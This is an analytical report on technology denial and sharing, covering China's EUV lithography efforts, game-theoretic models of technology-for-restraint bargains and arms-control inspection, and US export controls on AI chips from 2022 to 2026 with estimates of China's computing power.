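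The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to block sales of the machines to China, and the Dutch have withheld the export licence since 2019. ASML says that no customer in China has ever bought one.

### The Shenzhen prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished an EUV prototype early that year. The account rests mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. They said the machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. It filled most of a factory floor because the team, after failing to match the size of ASML's machine, had made theirs much larger to get more power. The optics were its main weakness. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

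The team included retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers, at least some of whom worked under false names. China had been offering chip experts abroad signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000 since 2019. About a hundred recent graduates disassembled and reassembled parts of lithography machines while a camera filmed each desk. The project salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through companies that hid the real buyer.

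Reuters' sources said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. This counts somewhat against the Gillis' view that an engineer who changed sides would bring only a fraction of the necessary knowledge. As a group, the veterans evidently knew enough to build a crude machine, though they lacked Zeiss's skill in making the mirrors.

James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that the prototype had still made no chips by August 2026. In October, a Chinese startup, Langdao Silex, exhibited an EUV light source that it said produced more than 15 watts. The company kept the device switched off, and Tom's Hardware could not verify its claims (*China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). ASML has used sources of about 250 watts for commercial production since 2018 and is working towards 1,000 watts.

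Even that comparison overstates Langdao's progress, because ASML measures the light after the machine has collected and focused it, while Langdao seems to measure it at the plasma. Langdao's specifications fit this reading, since a 1,000-watt laser that turns 2 percent of its energy into EUV light would produce 20 watts at the plasma. Langdao expects to bring its source to market in three to five years. Some estimates cited by DonanımHaber put a complete commercial Chinese machine eight to ten years away.

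China has only just begun to produce the older kind of machine. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that the first Chinese immersion machines, the most capable DUV type, had gone into limited production. ASML has sold such machines since the mid-2000s. James puts China's target at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

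Chinese chipmakers have meanwhile made some advanced chips without EUV by splitting a fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them one after another with imported DUV machines. In Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, the lithography expert Chris Mack says that three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and that EUV is cheaper when four or more are needed. Each extra exposure must also line up with the earlier ones, so more chips come out faulty. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has used this method to get close to the density of what the industry calls 5-nanometre chips. Denying China EUV has therefore made its advanced chips more expensive and held back their quality, but it has not stopped China from making them.

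ASML's reliance on many suppliers can also work against the countries that control it. In his newsletter *Chip Wars Update*, the commentator kdwalmsley says that China has restricted rare-earth exports to a German company that makes coating materials for ASML. He links to a Bloomberg headline from October 2026 about an EU plan to lift sanctions on a Chinese firm to save an ASML supplier.

### Which denials have been tested

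EUV machines are expensive and made in small numbers, unlike the cheap, mass-produced computers that the United States lost control of in the 1990s, and a smuggled machine would still need specialists to install it and keep it running. They are close to the kind of target Goswami recommends, a single critical technology that is hard to reverse-engineer. Fighter engines are equally hard to copy, but Russia, China's most important supplier, never joined the United States and its allies in withholding them.

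In both technologies, the hardest skill is making a few parts almost perfectly. As the Bucy Report would have predicted, China flew Russian engines for decades without learning from them how to cast a reliable turbine blade, which it could learn only by trial and error.

A lead also lasts longer when the leader keeps improving, and ASML has improved its machines faster than the United States has improved its fighter engines. The F-22's engine dates from the 1990s, and the United States has since put only one more powerful fighter engine into service, the F-35's. That slow pace gives a persistent follower time to catch up. ASML, by contrast, is trying to quadruple the power of its light source little more than a decade after it reached 250 watts, so a Chinese machine that matched ASML's 2019 model would still be well behind.

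Decades of evidence show that fighter engines are hard to build. China worked on the WS-10 for more than twenty years before its air force adopted it as standard, and for longer before it replaced Russian engines across the fleet. The record for EUV machines is shorter, since China has been denied them for only about seven years. ASML itself took eighteen years to get from a prototype to commercial chips, so China's failure to do so in seven is weak evidence about whether it can copy the machine.

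The delay in *using* EUV is much easier to judge. A Chinese chipmaker had already ordered a machine from ASML when the Dutch withheld the licence, so without the controls China would have had one at about that time, and nearly all the years since count as delay. Like earlier denials, the controls may also lead China to build its own machine sooner. If the first Chinese machine prints a working chip in 2030, as people close to the Shenzhen project expect, the denial will have lasted eleven years by then, and it will be longer before a factory can rely on such a machine.

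## When a leader gains by sharing: the bargaining models

A leader that shares a technology can ask for limits on its use in return. Denying China EUV machines sets no limits on how China may use one it builds itself. Political scientists have used game theory to work out when both sides would accept a trade of technology for limits, and whether each could check that the other was keeping to it.

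### Sharing in return for staying out of a race

In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model two states racing towards a breakthrough that would give the winner a large and lasting advantage. They have "transformative AI" in mind, but the same mathematics would fit other races where being first matters a great deal.

Each state has some units of basic knowledge, and the leader starts at least one unit ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research may produce a discovery, which adds a unit. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, which hurts both states equally. Neither state knows how many units the breakthrough will take. At the end of the period, whichever state is ahead can give the other some of its knowledge. The leader has already tested this knowledge, so the follower can use it without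 risking a new failure.

The model has seven main quantities. The values here come from the paper's own worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | What one unit of basic knowledge earns per period, in total | 0.9 |
| ν | Chance that a state doing research makes a discovery in a period | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that the front-runner's next discovery is the breakthrough | 0.1 |
| τ | What the winner gains per period after the breakthrough | 1 |
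| κ | What the loser pays per period after the breakthrough | 4 |
| λϕ | Average cost per period, to each state, of the failures one researcher causes | 0.25 |
| δ | Present value of 1 received next period | 0.95 |

With these values, a leader working alone would need 25 periods on average to reach the breakthrough. Until then, it earns 0.9 per period from a unit of basic knowledge that only it has. Once the follower has the unit too, each of them earns 0.45 per period from it.

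Under the deal, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it keeps that discovery and gives the follower one older unit, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a unit or the follower starts doing research, the deal ends for good and both go back to racing. This threat, which game theorists call a "grim trigger", is the only way to enforce the deal, because no court has authority over the two states.

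### Too close or too far behind

When small advances bring little benefit, a follower that is far enough behind gives up even if the leader offers it nothing. When they bring somewhat more, even a distant follower would keep doing research to achieve them. The leader may still offer it a deal if the follower's accidents would be harmful enough. In both situations, a large gap prevents a race.

When small advances are even more valuable, a distant follower would keep going, but the leader no longer fears it enough to share. A deal then requires a gap between them that is neither too large nor too small, which Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks effect". It also requires frequent discoveries, a breakthrough that is probably a long way off, and high stakes. If small advances are too valuable, no gap allows a deal.

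In the worked example, a follower one unit behind refuses the leader's free knowledge. Racing would cost it 1.25 per period in research and failures, but it has a good chance of overtaking the leader, and winning would turn a loss of 4 per period into a gain of 1. At a gap of two, the follower's chances are poor enough that it prefers the free knowledge, and the leader is still worried enough about losing to provide it. At a gap of three or more, the follower would accept but the leader refuses, because it will probably win anyway and would rather keep earning 0.9 from each new unit than 0.45.

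Lower stakes make a deal harder. Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 and left everything else the same. The follower would now accept a deal at any gap, but the leader refuses at every gap. The leader refuses because the difference between winning and losing has fallen from 5 per period to 2, while each unit it hands over still lowers its payoff by 0.45.

The exact gaps mean little outside the example because nobody can count a country's knowledge in units. More generally, a leader may see no reason to bargain if it waits until its lead is overwhelming, and if it waits until the follower has nearly caught up, the follower may have no reason to bargain.

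### Why sharing can bind where cash cannot

The leader could offer money instead. A follower paid all at once could keep the money and continue its research, so the leader would have to pay in instalments. But while only the leader does research, the gap widens. Eventually the follower is too far behind to race, and the leader can stop paying. A follower that expects this would start racing shortly before that point, so the leader would stop paying a little earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier instalment, back to the first, so the two never make the deal.

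Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the knowledge gap stays the same. The follower can always go back to racing, so the leader always has a reason to keep its promise. Selling the follower the *use* of a technology without the knowledge behind it would probably work more like a cash payment, since the knowledge gap would still widen.

Cash deals and sharing deals both work for some parameter values, and only cash deals work for others. Sharing has the advantage when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far away.

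Stafford and Trager also looked at what happens when one side cannot see what the other is doing. In one version, the follower can do research in secret while still receiving knowledge from the leader, but it cannot openly use what it discovers, and a failure would expose the research. Sometimes the follower gains by cheating, and the leader, expecting this, refuses to share. But if the breakthrough is distant, or failures are likely or harmful, the follower does better by keeping the deal, even without monitoring.

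In another version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the two agree that it will hand over one unit every few periods instead of one per discovery. This can also work, but it is fragile because a leader that has had bad luck making discoveries may have nothing left to hand over, and the follower can't tell that from cheating.

In each of these versions, only one side lacks information, and both still know the size of the gap at the start. Knowing the gap can itself be dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a separate model in which states can trade safety for speed. In this model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. On balance, the risk of disaster is lower when states know each other's capabilities than when each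 knows only its own, except in races where a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a test

Stafford and Trager test their model on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, Washington and Moscow had agreed only on the treaty's ban on new nuclear-weapon states. Countries without the bomb objected, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 could build one within a decade. Starting in the second half of 1967, the superpowers added the promises about civilian technology. This fits the Goldilocks effect quite well, since these countries were close enough to be a threat but not so close that the offer was worthless to them. The failure of the 1946 talks also fits, with Stalin as the follower one unit behind.

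Dane Swango, a critic whose work the two discuss, argues that the treaty wasn't really such a trade, because the United States had not committed itself to helping the countries that signed and kept sharing with some that didn't. The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the link between membership and help grew stronger after India's 1974 nuclear test, as most big suppliers made membership a condition of their help. Access to civilian technology then persuaded some states to join. The bargain in the model therefore describes the regime of the 1980s better than the intentions behind the 1968 treaty.

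The treaty also made the same promise to every member, including many that could not have built a bomb for decades. A leader in the Goldilocks range would have offered those members nothing. The superpowers may have wanted to reduce the risk of nuclear accidents, a motive the model allows for, but it is at least as likely that they could not write a general treaty with a different offer for each country.

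Two other differences matter more for anyone who wants to copy the arrangement. First, the follower in the model must remain able to resume the race, because that ability makes the leader keep its side of the deal. Nuclear suppliers have spent decades trying to deny other countries that ability, and Fuhrmann's work on civilian assistance suggests why. Second, the follower in the model agrees to certain defeat. In the example, it loses 4 per period for ever once the leader has its breakthrough, and the game ends there, so it can't bargain over how the leader uses its victory. Countries that gave up the bomb often had an American security guarantee, which the model leaves out.

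The threat of a resumed race may also fail to keep the leader in a deal. Iran kept its centrifuges under the 2015 agreement and could clearly resume enriching uranium beyond the agreement's limits. The United States left anyway, and Iran then exceeded those limits, as the grim trigger would predict.

Stafford and Trager count a firm's knowledge as the state's if the state can control access to it, but real firms would object to their government giving away what they sell. The model also has only two players, so it leaves out any ally or rival who might make the follower a better offer. Competition between suppliers is central to Gheorghe's explanation in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). She argues that without a cartel to regulate sales, more suppliers enter the market and compete, which makes it easier for a buyer to get what it needs for a bomb.

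### Inspection that reveals too much

States can sometimes accept imperfect monitoring, but few would stake their security on a deal they could not check at all. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to monitoring is that inspectors might see more than they need to check compliance.

Their model has one state that may secretly arm and another that wants to stop it. Suppose an attempt to arm costs *k* and has a chance *p* of succeeding in a given period. Success becomes obvious at once, and the other state has a chance *d* of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let *g* be what the first state would gain by being armed, compared with what it would get if the deal collapsed. Let *S* be the biggest reward the other state could offer for good behaviour without making itself worse off. Leaving out discounting, the first state will keep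 a deal if:

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × g − k

The left side is the chance of losing the reward multiplied by its size, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating. With invented values of 0.1 for p, 60 for g, 1 for k and 20 for S, cheating is worth 5, so the chance of detection must be at least 17 percent. If spies and satellites have only a 10 percent chance of detecting cheating, the deal needs inspectors.

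Inspectors may also discover where a state keeps its missiles or how badly its army is equipped. Above some level of access, the inspecting state would rather use this information to attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If that level corresponds to a 30 percent chance of detection, both sides can accept inspections with a 17 to 30 percent chance. In a more secretive state the limit might be 12 percent, and then no inspection is both thorough enough for the inspecting state and safe enough for the inspected one.

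Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only cheating, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, by adding inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Distrust alone therefore can't explain why arms control is rare.

Iraq after the 1991 war is their most striking case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the special security service, which was responsible for both guarding him and hiding weapons work. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger of letting inspectors in. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign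 that Iraq had weapons to hide.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. That goes further than the evidence, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman also treat the American campaign against Saddam mainly as a means of disarming him. If Washington wanted him gone for other reasons, letting inspectors into every palace would not have protected him.

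In theory, a neutral inspector could remove the problem by reporting only whether a state was complying. But the CIA infiltrated the United Nations inspections in Iraq. Better instruments have helped more. In the early 1980s, the Americans proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they could not accept such visits themselves. For the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, they devised a sensor for use at one missile plant. It could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

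Coe and Vaynman also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Vaynman's more recent work brings in domestic politics. According to New Books Network's summary of her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, the uncertainty from a change of leader or unrest can sometimes make arms control possible.

### Which technologies inspectors can check

The danger of inspection also depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) sorts technologies by two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. The harder they are to tell apart, the more closely an observer needs to look to catch cheating. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is widely used, an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others.

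| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships, aircraft, artillery: deals with restricted inspection or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material, chemical weapons: close inspection of a narrow range of activities | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: hardly any workable deals |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. Five were both hard to distinguish and widely used. Of these five, only biotechnology led to an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

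Space technology is a good test because it changed categories. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence was confident that it could tell a scientific satellite from a bomb in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such bombs without providing for inspection. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and satellites were becoming important to armies and businesses. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was civilian but could not work out how to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed for a ban could reveal too much.

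Worsening relations could also explain the failure. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the first talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the superpowers signed an agreement on long-range missiles in June of that year. Their reply is convincing for the first round of talks, but less so for the second.

Missiles are a harder example to interpret. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. In another article, Vaynman and Volpe say that satellites had little to do with it, and that missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets once both countries put them in underground silos. Both changes happened in the same years, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

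The classification does help explain why states tolerated nuclear inspectors. Enrichment plants are hard to classify as civilian or military, but they are separate from the rest of a country's forces and industry. The West German officials who worried in 1967 that inspectors would expose trade secrets didn't raise the same worry about their army. They also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

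Vaynman and Volpe studied only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They left out components such as microprocessors, as well as encryption and manufacturing techniques, and so excluded most of what CoCom tried to control. They expect most of these technologies to be hard to distinguish and widely used, but states have rarely tried to limit them by treaty, so there is little evidence either way.

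### Two leaders acting together

A follower with two possible suppliers can use each to get better terms from the other. The United States and the Soviet Union first shared nuclear technology with their own allies, such as France and China, and then worked together on the IAEA, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019).

In an earlier article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the regime that followed rested on a bargain among willing countries and collusion between the superpowers, and that each depended on the other. Most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers, but would stay out only if they expected their neighbours to do the same. A few wanted the bomb regardless and had to be coerced, which the superpowers could manage because there were so few of them. The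 superpowers also had to act together, because otherwise either could have gained by helping a state that the other was punishing.

On this account, the superpowers changed their minds about sharing because France and China became more difficult allies once they had the bomb. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees in *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017). He thinks Moscow's main concern was always West Germany, and that both sides wanted to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other.

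India's 1974 test supports Nuti's argument. If the superpowers had been jointly enforcing a general rule, Moscow should have objected, but it refrained from criticising India, which could help to balance China. A Soviet diplomat had explained a few years earlier that the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. American policy could be just as selective. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Defense Secretary Harold Brown said of Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". Washington and Moscow did cooperate in the Nuclear Suppliers Group after 1974, so collusion describes their export controls better than their treatment of states they found useful.

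Two superpowers could also treat each holdout separately. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* describes the spread of the bomb as the result of many local rivalries, in which each country arms for fear that its neighbour will. The superpowers could combine threats and bribes to suit each case. This approach covers the many followers that Stafford and Trager leave out, but still depends on the superpowers wanting the same thing.

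Coe and Vaynman designed their model for a world with two dominant powers. China is now a third, and in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, Petrovics (2026) warns that competition among the three is weakening the cooperation that the nuclear regime was built on. Bell and colleagues (2023) expect the United States to find it harder to make and keep deals with states that might seek the bomb, and to have to "pay more" for those it gets.

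## Denying China AI chips and models, 2022–2026

The United States has so far offered China little access to AI in return for limits on how China uses it. Since October 2022 it has mostly tried to keep the best AI chips from China, and in June 2026 it also briefly restricted foreign access to finished models. Chips are an obvious target because a laboratory needs many thousands of them, running for weeks or months, to train a leading model. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

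### The rules and their gaps

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, goods for Chinese supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had set a wider aim, saying the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

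The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and legally sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, says it used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the basis of the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025.

In October 2023 the Bureau closed this gap by dropping the test of connection speed. The main limit became a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). A second limit applies to "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area, so that a manufacturer can't escape the rule by splitting one powerful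 chip into several small ones. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the revision also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop China from buying through them.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. It has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP but more memory, which makes it good at running trained models. The U.S. government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and let them resume that summer as part of a deal with Beijing over rare earths.

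Two narrower rules dealt with China's own chips. The first, in December 2024, restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). The second came in January 2025, after a TSMC-made part was found inside a Huawei AI processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out the checks that foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, should carry out on their customers.

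By then Chinese companies had an easier option, renting chips in other countries. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud businesses. He said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies.

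In its last days, the Biden administration responded with the AI diffusion rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and Malaysia, would get a quota equal to about 50,000 H100s through the end of 2027, with extra allowances for approved companies. The government set the quota in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, so it would have covered only about 13,000 of the newer GB300 chips.

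The diffusion rule also required licences to export the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced models, unless the developer had already published them. CSIS warned that middle-tier countries might turn to open-weight models as a result, and that China was the most prolific source of them.

The diffusion rule's main requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce them, so nobody ever had to comply. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that the administration gave no plan for a replacement. The administration did warn data centres that training models for Chinese customers could bring penalties if the models might be used for weapons or military intelligence.

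The United States then eased its restrictions on chip sales to China itself. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow exports of Nvidia's H200. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, subject to security conditions. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20.

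Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200, to push them towards Chinese chips. ByteDance and Alibaba still asked for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The Bureau returned the applications without deciding on them.

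### Twelve million TPP

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau released a rule on "remote access", which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will let companies from China, 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, or Macau use more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) in total. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese, wherever the company itself is registered. Linked data centres count as one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the limit into an equivalent amount of hardware.

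| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The limit allows only a small cluster. CSIS says OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. At 4,992 TPP each, those chips total about 125 million TPP, or ten times the limit. Even a Chinese company that only wants to run a popular model for its customers could easily need more than the rule allows.

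The supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't answer, the Bureau presumes the supplier knew about the Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed can come under the rule if their owner later rents them to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

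The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the user is, because the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion there. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that buyers with American headquarters or parents are exempt if certain reports go to the Bureau. The rule also leaves foundries fewer ways to treat a Chinese-designed chip as too weak to need a licence, and it formally rescinded the diffusion rule.

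The new rule also has gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses the next video in an app. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this company to be ByteDance. To apply the exemption, an official would have to work out how much of the company's computing is used to choose videos and how much to train chatbots.

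The Bureau's legal authority is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau used to advise cloud companies that selling computing capacity was not an export, and it had supported a bill in Congress to give it more power over remote access. The Bureau now argues that its 2023 rule already banned supplying chips to a foreign data centre used mainly by Chinese companies. A data centre operator that challenged this in court could quote the Bureau's earlier advice.

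### Counting China's computing

Estimates of China's computing power convert each chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak speed with an H100's. This leaves out memory and software, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, Chinese production and chips rented abroad, and got a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

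A companion article in ChinaTalk also got 2.8 million H100-equivalents, by estimating how much computing China's AI services needed. It started from a minimum of 558,000 for China's training and services, then multiplied by five on the assumption that only a fifth of all Chinese chips were in use at any moment. Its plausible range for that share was 10 to 30 percent, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million, so the match between the two articles is weak confirmation.

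Later counts are higher. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, puts the current total at 4.6 million and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. About 65 percent of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips.

#### Diverted chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the low end would be correct only if hardly any smuggling went unnoticed. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000.

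Trade statistics provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares the $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia that China recorded in 2024 and 2025 with the $0.6 billion in exports that Malaysia recorded. The two countries may classify goods differently. Even if the entire $3.2 billion gap was smuggled servers, it would cover at most about 130,000 H100s at $25,000 each, so most of the chips in Epoch's median estimate would have to have come by other routes.

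Procurement records show even less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips from uncredentialed companies as part of much larger contracts.

The biggest suspected case concerns Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that rents computing to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. It has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation, and the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips to China. Renting out chips kept in Malaysia would raise a different legal question from shipping them to China.

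Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of spying for China. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November at Trump's urging. *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) quotes the board as saying that senior officials' assurances had satisfied it that his return posed "no national security risk". Congressional committees are still investigating, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Action News Jax). The spying and diversion allegations remain unproven. On the day Huang returned, *Live Updates* (Evans, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department planned to put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

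#### Rented chips

ChinaTalk estimates that in November 2026 Chinese companies got about a fifth of their computing from chips rented abroad. Among clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the kind needed to train a leading model, the share was a third, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports similar figures from IFP of a quarter of all Chinese computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

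These estimates depend on guesses about who uses which building. ChinaTalk put the rented share at more than a third in April, then changed the figure after building a new model. It is clearer where the computing is located, as about 94 percent of the overseas computing that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor. Three large buildings are much easier to watch than thousands of parcels, so rented computing may be the easiest of these routes to close.

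ChinaTalk also modelled the new rule's effect and estimated that, by the end of 2028, every 10 percent of rented computing the rule stops would set back China's large-cluster computing by a little more than a month. At that rate, the six-month delay in the article's title would require stopping roughly half of the rented computing. ChinaTalk says the largest unknown is how much the rule will stop, which depends on how many licences the Bureau grants and how much computing leaks through intermediaries.

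#### Chinese-made chips

Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, the share could fall to about 1 percent by 2028. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who supports the controls, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s this year, or 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States.

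The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which the December 2024 rule restricted. Chinese factories also lack EUV lithography. Both constraints limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can make, even when their designs are good. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, accepted that Chinese hardware was closing the gap in computing speed and data transfer, but thought these bottlenecks would keep China behind.

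DeepSeek plans to train its next major model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, but so far Chinese laboratories seem to prefer Nvidia's. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a social media post that he had found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which cannot legally be exported to China. If he is right, the laboratories either rented the chips or used smuggled ones.

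### How far behind the models are

Counting all these routes, IFP estimates that the United States still has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. The gap between their models is much smaller. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American ones did six and a half months earlier. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) attributes the same figure to IFP's analysis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Just Security gives an average lag of about seven months since 2023, so the gap has apparently changed little.

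An index of this kind measures a model's best score on tests that its developer may have prepared for. It doesn't show how many customers a country has enough chips to serve. It also can't include unreleased models, so the leader may be further ahead than its public products suggest.

On Arena, another popular measure, people compare two answers and choose the better one. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one there by 1,503 points to 1,464. On the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Stanford's AI Index called this a gap of 2.7 percent, but percentages of Arena scores mean little because the scale has no natural zero. Arena also makes the gap look small because most people don't ask questions hard enough to separate the best models.

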